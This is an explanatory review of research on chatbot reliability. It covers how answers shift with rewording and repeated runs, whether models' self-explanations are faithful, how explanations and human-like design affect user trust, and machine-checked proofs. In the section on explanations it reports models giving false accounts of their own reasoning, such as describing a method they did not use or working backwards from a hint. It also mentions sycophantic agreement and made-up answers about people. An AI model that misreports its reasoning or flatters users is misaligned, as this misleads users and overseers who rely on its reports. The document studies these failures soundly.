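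The short factual questions are the closest to what people look up, and GPT-4.1's answers to them varied a lot with the wording. It answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording, 49.2% in at least one wording and 25.0% in every wording. For about a third of the questions it got right in the original wording, another wording produced a wrong answer or none. The 49.2% and 25.0% figures depend on how many wordings the researchers try. If a model had an independent 90% chance of being right on each wording, it would get all of them right 66% of the time with four wordings but 43% of the time with eight.

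Faghih and colleagues take the 49.2% as a sign of what GPT-4.1 knows but cannot always retrieve. They argue that a correct answer is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, since even someone who knows that the capital of France is a city would have thousands to choose from. This seems too generous, because a model that has narrowed a bridge's opening year to 1940 or 1950 will probably give the right year at least once in eight attempts without having settled on either. Some of the extra correct answers may well reflect knowledge, but users can't retrieve it without knowing which wording works.

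As a remedy, the team also tried having the model reword the question several times before answering. Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, but wrong answers often increased much more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it attempted many questions it had previously declined. That leaves someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones worse off. GPT-4.1 did better, gaining 2.4 percentage points in correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

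Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally steadier. But on the short factual questions, the three largest Qwen 3 models changed their labels more often with reasoning switched on, with the 32B version going from 15.0% to 20.5%. This is probably because reasoning helps with arithmetic, where the steps lead to the answer, but can't supply a date that the model never learned. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models on reworded medical questions and found that those with medical training were not consistently steadier than general ones either.

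Faghih and colleagues point out that sensitivity to wording is also unfair, because people differ in dialect and in how well they write the language. People whose phrasing happens to suit the model get better answers.

### Newer models, asked ten times

The Maryland study tested nothing newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, which are now well behind the best models. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, tested more recent ones, but repeated each question word for word instead of rewording it. They chose 270 requests for advice on digital security and privacy from real chatbot conversations, and put each one to five models ten times. They left the models on their default settings, which for the commercial ones included web search and reasoning, so the results are close to what an ordinary user would see.

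To compare two answers, they picked out the sentences that dealt with the points a good answer should cover, and had a program judge whether the sentences from one answer supported those from the other. They counted a request as consistently answered if the average score across all 45 pairs of its ten answers was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Requests answered consistently | Average quality (out of 10) |
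|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

These figures are high, but the test is lenient, because an average above 0.5 can still include pairs that contradict each other. For example, Kim and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, makes a website safe. According to one answer, HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain name, but according to another, it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality, so a test that graded each one separately would have passed both, even though the second would give a reader a false idea of what the padlock means.

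The Maryland team asked for obscure facts and changed the wording, while Kim and colleagues asked for common advice and kept the wording fixed, so their results don't show that newer models are steadier than GPT-4.1. Advice on passwords is all over the web, so a model is likely to give one answer much more often than any other.

Answers vary far more when a question has many acceptable answers. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly gave frontier models the same set of customer comments and asked for the main themes, such as the top five reasons customers had written in. They measured the change between two runs as 1 − 2M/(K₁ + K₂), where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two lists and M is the number that match. If two lists of five share one theme, the score is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. Given 1,000 comments, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.765, so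 most of its themes changed between runs. The program matched themes by name, so some apparent changes may be the same theme under a new label.

The score fell to 0.104 when the system worked from a fixed list of categories, with every comment already sorted. Many people ask models for the main causes of a war or the chief risks of a medicine, and the model must also decide what belongs on those lists. The study suggests that a user should treat such a list as one of several that the same model might have written.

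### Is reliability keeping up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University asked whether models have become more reliable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The researchers divided reliability into four parts with twelve measures, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures have serious consequences.

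| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds of action taken, in the order of actions, and in cost |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives technical faults, changes of data format, and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
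| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

An agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if its attempts all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. The researchers apply the formula to repeated runs, but it works equally well on the four wordings of each of the three bridge questions. Their values of p are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, so they score 1, 0.25 and 0.25, for an average of 0.5.

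The formula separates consistency from accuracy. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of its tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that has a 60% chance on every task has the same accuracy but scores only 0.04. The first is much easier to work with because users can learn which tasks not to give it. But with few attempts per task, the score overstates an erratic agent's consistency. If success were a coin toss, the average score would be 0.2 instead of 0 with five attempts per task, the number used at Princeton, because five tosses can't split evenly.

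Over the two years, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on a set of customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Outcome consistency stayed low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a problem. The agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded, and the latest models improved on this only modestly.

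The comparison between old and new models may understate progress in consistency. The team set the temperature to zero where they could but had to leave reasoning models on their makers' default settings, so some of the newer models may have varied more because the software was still choosing tokens at random. The measure of robustness to rewording can overstate consistency, because it divides average accuracy after rewording by average accuracy before and caps the result at 1. Qwen 3 1.7B would have scored 1 on the misconception questions in Maryland, since its average went up slightly, even though its label changed on 23% of them.

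Results about agents apply only partly to answering questions. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 67% of the time. A chatbot that writes a date from its parameters has far fewer chances to go wrong. But a chatbot that searches the web, chooses pages and combines them is also doing a task with several steps, though fewer than a typical agent, and GAIA's easiest tasks are simple lookups. The Princeton results are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot will get a famous date right twice in a row, but a better guide to what happens when it has to research an answer.

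Rabanser and colleagues think that moderate reliability may be enough for search assistants and other tools whose output a person reviews before using it. This is plausible for a programmer, who can run the code to see whether it works, but less so for someone looking up a fact, who has little to check the answer against.

### Steady and wrong

Consistency is not worth much by itself. On the short factual questions in Maryland, GPT-4.1 mini changed its label half as often as GPT-4.1 (on 7% of questions against 14%), but it got 79.9% of the questions wrong and only 15.7% right. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its label on less than 2% of questions because it declined to answer 97% of them. Llama 4, the most consistent model in the security study, also gave the worst advice, reaching a good standard on 47% of requests compared with 98% for GPT-5.5.

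Some variation is also welcome. A user who asks for retirement toast ideas wants the second batch to differ from the first. An agent that can take several routes to a goal may also cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would score well on consistency and be useless. They advise people to leave out any of the twelve measures that conflict with a tool's purpose.

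Variation is harder to justify when people are looking up facts, since the year a bridge opened doesn't depend on who asks or how. Yet making a model more consistent without making it more accurate could leave users worse off, because asking again would no longer reveal that the model was uncertain between 1940 and 1950. Reducing variation is worthwhile when it results from the model learning the answer.

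## Can a user learn why a model gave its answer?

Someone who gets 1940 from a chatbot one day and 1950 the next will probably want to know why. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguishes three forms of opacity in machine learning that can keep them from finding out, and chatbots have all three.

Three obstacles make it hard for a user to learn why a model gave its answer. First, the makers of the leading commercial models don't publish the parameters or the training text, and they usually show only a summary of a reasoning model's steps. Second, most people lack the expertise to read those files even if they had them. Third, the computation is hard to explain. A model does billions of multiplications to produce one token, using numbers set by training rather than chosen by a person. An engineer with full access could list every multiplication behind an answer such as "1950"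 and still have no explanation short enough for a person to follow.

Publishing everything about a model would end the secrecy around it, but its answers would still be hard to understand. Anyone can download the parameters of an open model such as Qwen 3, but they do little to explain its answers to the person who asked. A company can also easily blame a model's complexity when the obstacle is its own decision not to publish.

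### Asking the model

Burrell was writing about spam filters and credit scores, which give no reasons, whereas a chatbot will explain its answer to anyone who asks. But that explanation is also generated text, and the model learned to write explanations from people's descriptions of how people do things. It can therefore give a good account of how a person would have reached the answer, whether or not the model computed it that way.

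Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers at the company, which makes the Claude models, looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced how some features strengthened or weakened others. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave the correct answer, 95, which is the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method, in which you add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

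The researchers' account has experimental support that Claude's own account lacks, because they can alter the features and see whether the answer changes. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

A user who asks "Why did it say 95?" may want to know how the model produced the answer or why they should believe it. The schoolbook method is a false account of how Claude got 95, but it is a good reason to believe the answer, since anyone can add up the columns. A false account does more harm when the reader can't check the steps. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation they could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that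 led there.

Tracing a model's computation is impractical for a user who wants to know why it gave a particular answer. Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the process behind an answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Nobody can observe the whole process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness with indirect tests. Different tests can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

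One common test of a model's explanation is to delete the words that were supposedly important. Suppose a model's explanation for answering 1940 is that the question mentioned the "first" bridge. If the answer is still 1940 after someone deletes "first", the explanation looks unfaithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such tests are unreliable for language models. Deleting a comma or just running the model again can change its answer, so a change doesn't show that the deleted word mattered in the way the explanation described.

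They also question the explanations themselves, arguing that a model has no access to the process that generates its text, that asking it to explain can alter its answer, and that it may favour whatever explanation will please the user. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, another paper from 2026, found a similar weakness in models' reports about their own condition. When the researchers framed a situation differently, reports such as "I'm uncertain" changed even though the underlying state stayed the same.

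The best evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. If a model says that a patient probably has heart disease, and that age was the deciding factor, the observer should expect a different answer for a similar but much younger patient. Their test went as follows:

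1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a case and explains its answer.
2. A second model sees the question and the answer, and predicts what the first will say about a real case that differs in one or two details.
3. The second model predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with what the first model actually says.

They then divided the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible, which gives (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀), where A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ is the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the improvement is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%.

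Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations delivered between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. They therefore carry information, but most of it may not be about the model. Explanations from a model in another family that had given the same answer worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, these explanations delivered 31.7% of the possible improvement, compared with 35.9% for the model's own. In all five families, the other model's explanations delivered roughly nine-tenths of the gain. A person or another model that knows a model predicted heart disease can make a fair guess at the reasons.

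Mayne and colleagues take the remaining tenth as a sign that models have some knowledge of their own workings. The difference was statistically significant in every model family, which counts against the view that models have no such knowledge. But the advantage is small, and the observers in this experiment were other models rather than people.

Some explanations were misleading. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going, on the principle that the car should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A user who read only the first answer could not have known that the stated principle didn't determine the choice.

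### What explanations do to the people who read them

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, as the schoolbook method does for the answer 95. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know that. Its answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, which gave reasons to believe the answer rather than an account of how Theta had reached it.

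| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Participants agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. The bottom row starts high because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

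Explanations could still help on balance, despite these figures. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had reacted in the same way, explanations would have raised the share of questions people got right from about 63% to 72%, because most of the extra answers they accepted would have been correct. The harm would come from the tenth of questions that Theta got wrong, where people most need a warning but an explanation reassures them.

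Three of the twelve explanations that argued for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which could have warned participants that the answers were wrong. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because only three explanations were inconsistent, other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

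Asking the system follow-up questions didn't help much either. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then try again using follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. The participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared types of explanation on harder material. In the study, 125 high school graduates each judged the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. The participants knew some science but mostly couldn't solve the problems, and they earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. They were in five groups of 25, and each group saw something different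 beside the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's reasoning steps | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the steps | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

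Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning steps and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. Reasoning steps led people to accept many more right answers without changing how often they accepted wrong ones, which is an improvement. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and by that measure the group with no explanation did worst, at 47.3%. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, by about four percentage points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Chance could also explain the lower figure with arguments for and against, though showing both sides deserves a larger trial.

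The last column shows that participants found the arguments more helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answers than the steps R1 had actually written. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments afterwards, without any information about how R1 had reached its answers. Readers' feeling that they understand the process therefore appears to be poor evidence that they do.

This supports a suggestion by Herrewijnen and colleagues that people should treat a model's explanation as an argument to weigh, not as a report on what happened inside it. In medicine, for instance, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This approach suits doctors, who can judge the evidence, better than patients looking up their own symptoms.

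### Trusting a box without opening it

Perhaps users don't need to know why a model gave its answer. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients come to trust their pacemakers by finding that they keep working. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, uses such cases to argue that seeing inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Shen thinks people need to be able to run the model as often as they like and see what it does. They should first specify a "contract" that states what they trust the model to do, on what kinds of input, and what counts as success. They can then use evidence about its behaviour, such as test results, to estimate how likely it is to fulfil the contract.

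The examples do show that seeing inside isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because someone who understood how Claude adds 36 and 59 would still have to find out how often the method goes wrong. But testing may not be enough for a chatbot. An electrocardiogram machine does one job, and it will do the same job next year. Shen assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, and counts any random number the software draws as part of the input. A chatbot user doesn't control the random numbers and can't stop the company from replacing the model, and the old test results may not apply to the new one.

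The range of possible questions is a deeper problem. Suppose testers randomly sample 1,000 questions that people really ask, and the model gets them all right. The testers can then be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, because a model with a higher rate would almost certainly have made at least one mistake. But if one question in 200 is about drug doses, the test included only about five such questions. Getting all five right is consistent, at the same confidence level, with an error rate of up to 45% on doses. Testers can and should test doses separately, but they can't do this for every subject people might ask about.

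Looking inside a model can help users decide what to test. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a tiny model, built to add five-digit numbers, that failed on rare sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carry from the last column causes a carry in every other column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found a mechanism in larger models that would cause this kind of mistake. A model writes a number from left to right, so it must anticipate carries from columns it hasn't reached, and the models they studied looked only one digit ahead. Someone who knows this can go straight to the sums that will fail. Current chatbots can hand arithmetic to a program, but the example shows how understanding a model's mechanism can help users find errors that random testing would probably miss.

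Anthropic found that Claude declined by default to answer questions about people, and that recognising a name switched this refusal off. Sometimes this happened even when Claude knew nothing about the person except the name, and it then made something up. If other models work similarly, they may be more likely to make up an answer about an obscure detail of a famous bridge, such as who supplied the paint for the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, than about an unknown footbridge. Researchers can test that prediction and tell users the result, and users can act on it without looking inside the model.

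### Checking the answer instead of the machine

Test results describe a model's answers to other people's questions. Sometimes a user can check their own answer directly, and then they don't need to know how the model works or how accurate it has been. Mathematical proof is the clearest case, because programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, check every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that Lean needs even the trivial steps that mathematicians leave out.

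Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It first needs a definition of an even number, such as 2 times some whole number. It can then write the sum as 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is again 2 times a whole number. Lean, a proof checker, accepts this proof. If the model had written nonsense, Lean would have rejected it, and the model could have tried again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proof one of the best uses for language models, since their hallucinations do no harm there. The user has to trust the checker, but it is a small program that people can examine thoroughly.

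Machine checking now works for very large proofs. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof, by about 100 mathematicians, runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents are opaque, but Lean checked every step of their proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work also exposed a problem in one of the published arguments, so they proved that part another way.

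The method also works for software. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that the code it wrote is correct than have people review the code, and predicts that AI will make such proofs mainstream.

A checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. If someone mistakenly defined "even" as 3 times a whole number, Lean would accept the same proof with 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but the result would be about multiples of three. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. That is far less work than reading the proof, but it isn't trivial for a theorem whose statement mentions 26 exceptional groups. Similarly, if a model proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the program gives the right results, though a careless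 reader might take it to mean that the program is safe.

A proof can pass a checker without anyone understanding it. Reading Axiom's proof at one line per second, without stopping, would take about 16 months. This hardly matters for deciding whether to believe a theorem. But people also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true and how to prove the next one, and a checker's approval doesn't provide either.

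Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check. Some everyday answers are hard to find but easy to recognise, like the name of a half-remembered film. But the year a bridge opened can't be derived from axioms, so the user needs a record made by someone in a position to know. A link to such a record helps only if the page gives the same year. An answer to "What should I know before I take this medicine?" is even harder to check. The user can confirm each sentence against the leaflet in the box, but would have to read the whole leaflet to find out what the answer left out.

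## What makes models sound human, and does it raise trust?

When people can't check an answer, they may judge it by how it sounds. Chatbots sound like people, and critics worry that this makes users trust them more than they should. To test this, researchers have to separate a company's human-like design choices, such as giving a chatbot a name or a friendly tone, from anthropomorphism, which is when users attribute human traits to a system. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* that neither guarantees the other. For example, people see happy and sad faces in car headlights without any designer intending it.

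### Where the human manner comes from

A chatbot sounds human partly because of its training and partly because of the software around the model. Most of the features below come from one of four stages, but a few, such as courtesy, come from more than one.

| Stage | Human-like features it adds | How a maker could change them |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human text | Fluent prose, "I", phrases that express feeling | Train the habits out later, since the model needs human text to learn language |
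| Training as an assistant | A steady, helpful character, courtesy, warmth | Write different sample answers and reward a different tone |
| Standing instructions | A name, an informal tone, follow-up questions about the user | Rewrite a few sentences |
| The program that displays the answer | A chat window, a picture, a typing delay, one reply at a time | Change ordinary software |

People write "I" and apologise when they refuse, so a model that learns to continue their writing learns to do the same. Assistant training then narrows the many voices in that text to one character. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes how companies now treat this "character" or "persona" training as a goal in its own right. The software also places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first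 message.

A program can display a model's words as soon as they are ready, or hold them back to imitate a person typing. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) notes that commercial products typically give one reply to each prompt, though they could show several at once. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* says the choice to use a chat window, like the choice to use "I" and "me", helps create the illusion of a conversation partner.

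A maker could change nearly everything in the table except the fluent language, but that alone may be enough to make a model seem human. Until recently only people could hold a varied conversation, so listeners had good reason to take one as a sign of a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this impression of a mind "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They think it can persist even in people who know they are talking to a computer.

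Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, found that even subtle features of a model's output can make it seem human-like. They showed 350 Americans samples of model output and asked them to mark whatever seemed human-like and rewrite it. Two people judged each sample, and at least one found something human-like in about 80% of cases. Some examples were obvious, such as claims to think or remember. But one participant objected to a description of how people experience spirituality, because it suggested that the system understood the subject. Others picked out long answers that considered many aspects of a question. The 80% figure probably overstates how often people notice such things, since the researchers asked participants to look for them.

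Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary use in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and it was instructed not to pretend to be human. Even so, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious.

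When asked to explain in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned consciousness. More mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). This makes the figure for consciousness less startling, since many people will apparently tick "conscious" if a survey offers it, without having thought about it during the chat. The answers also suggest that the model seems human largely because it is good at conversation, which no maker would want to change, though the speed of its replies is easier to adjust.

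### The dispute over "I"

Ben Shneiderman, who argued for direct manipulation in the 1997 debates, objects to chatbots that call themselves "I". Kashmir Hill reported his view in The New York Times in December 2025 (the passage is reproduced by FlowingData). Shneiderman calls the desire to make machines seem human a "zombie idea" that won't die. In 2023 he noticed that ChatGPT had refused a request with an apology and the words "I won't be able to help". He suggested a message saying that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests, which would "clarify responsibility". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, agrees with him and would rather see AI built for specific tasks than "an everything machine".

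Shneiderman's rewording removes "I" and names the company that decided on the refusal. Naming the company seems more valuable because it tells users where to complain. A chatbot could do this and still use "I", as in "I can't help with that, because OpenAI designed me not to." "Unable to help with that request" avoids the pronoun but doesn't name the company.

Chatbots can avoid "I" in at least some replies without sounding clumsy, although clumsiness is the usual reason given for keeping the word. For the essay *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, Cooperman (2026) asked ChatGPT why chatbots use "I". The reply gave "This language model cannot answer that" as an awkward substitute for "I don't know", and added that nobody thinks a satnav is conscious because it announces "I have recalculated the route". Cooperman responded that "Try another approach" and "Could you please rephrase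 that" sound natural without "I". ChatGPT's next reply described such wording as more precise. That is weak evidence, since chatbots tend to produce replies that agree with their users, but Cooperman's examples are good anyway.

They work best for short instructions. An answer sometimes has to refer to the system that produced it, for instance to tell the user "I didn't search the web for this," which would help the user decide whether to check the answer. "No web search for this answer" would give the same information without a pronoun, so the main reason to use "I" is that it is easier to read.

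There is little evidence for Cooperman's deeper complaint that "I" turns a search for information into a relationship. Cohn and colleagues found in 2024 that "I" alone did not raise anthropomorphism overall, which counts against Cooperman's claim that the whole debate is about a single pronoun. Their result also fits the idea that models seem human mostly because they converse fluently.

Under the makers' own guidelines, however, a chatbot deceives people if it lies about what it is, while a friendly manner is part of the service. Anthropic directs Claude to be honest and to "never claim to be human", according to Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026), but this still allows Claude to write "I". Ibrahim and colleagues quote OpenAI's guidelines as calling for "empathetic" and "engaging" models, and Anthropic's as calling for a "warm relationship" with users. One of Anthropic's examples is a user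 grieving for her dog, to whom an impersonal reply would seem heartless.

Companies also have a commercial reason to make models sound human. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan told Hill that users' dependence on chatbots is a problem but also "good for business" (Hindi, 2025, in *Robert*). This doesn't show that companies chose a human-like manner to create dependence, because customers may simply like it. In the ten-country study, 76% of participants said they would prefer an AI system more human-like than the one they had just used.

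Díaz and colleagues studied how people in the technology industry deal with such choices. In October and November 2023 they held seven focus groups with 30 American workers, including engineers, designers, product managers, policy analysts and writers. The workers had competing ideas of what "human-like" meant and little guidance or policy to follow, so they relied on what they knew from their own part of the business. If a manager asks for a less human-like chatbot, for example, a designer might remove its picture and a writer might cut its apologies, while nobody changes the training that makes it agree with users. The findings probably apply more to the wider industry than to the leading AI companies, because only four of the 30 worked on training models.

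### Does sounding human raise trust?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this directly in a second study, with 2,400 people in six of their ten countries. They divided the human-like features into two sets. With the first set, the chatbot had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent) and a human emoji as its picture, used informal language, and varied the speed and length of its replies. With the second, it was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions, and adapted its personality to the user's style. Each participant talked to one of four versions, which had neither set, only the first, only the second, or both.

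The version with both sets scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the plainest version, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each set alone added about 0.2, so their effects added up. The combined gain was smaller than the difference between groups of countries in the first study, where the average rating was 3.98 in a group that included Brazil, Egypt and India, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

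The most human-like version of the chatbot seemed significantly more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but the effect was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan, although the paper's abstract describes the rise as reliable in all the countries. Across all participants, the human-like features didn't make the chatbot seem more intelligent or competent.

The researchers measured trust through behaviour, using a game with a reward at stake in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. In the usual version of this game, the points multiply once they are sent and the recipient decides how many to return, so people who send more are trusting the recipient to treat them fairly. Participants entrusted almost the same number of points to the most and least human-like versions of the chatbot. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more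 than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. But participants did send more messages to the most human-like version.

Results varied by country. Human-like design raised Brazilians' stated trust in AI, while Japanese participants reported less trust when the chatbot had the name, picture and informal style without the warmth. These findings are less certain than the paper's title implies. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plainest on six outcomes in six countries. Even if nothing had an effect, about five of these would pass the usual test of significance by chance. The researchers call the country results exploratory.

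A bigger problem with applying the study to tools that answer questions is that it measured a different kind of trust. Participants who entrusted points to a chatbot were relying on something like its good will, which is what Baier meant by trust. Someone looking up the year a bridge opened has to decide whether to accept an answer, and the study didn't test whether participants would accept a false one. The researchers also warn that the results may not carry over to medical or financial advice. They all did the work at Google, which has its own chatbot, so a replication by others would be welcome.

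*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 115 people, mostly around 20 years old, talked to Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the chatbot's instructions varied its warmth and competence, each at three levels. For the rest, the instructions varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each participant tried all nine combinations twice, for more than 2,000 interactions in total, and rated each combination on scales from 1 to 7.

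| Change from lowest to highest level | Effect on perceived human-likeness | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |

Warmth made the chatbot seem much more human, but trust depended mainly on competence. Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came from the increase from the lowest level to the middle one, so a chatbot that is already friendly would probably gain little trust by becoming friendlier. According to the paper's abstract, personal topics amplified these effects, but no difference between individual topics was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

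Warmth did raise trust somewhat here, unlike in the ten-country study. This may be because each participant used every version and could compare them, whereas Schimmelpfennig's participants saw only one. It may also be because participants risked nothing by giving a high rating, whereas players in a trust game can lose points. The researchers created "competence" by telling the same model how to behave, so the result doesn't show that people sensibly base their trust on competence. Participants may have been responding to how competent the model sounded, and the trust ratings don't show whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

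Articles about AI also use human-like language, often describing models as thinking or deciding. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions change readers' views. The 815 participants, all in the United States, read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version explained, for example, that nobody fully understands how models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether it is good for society.

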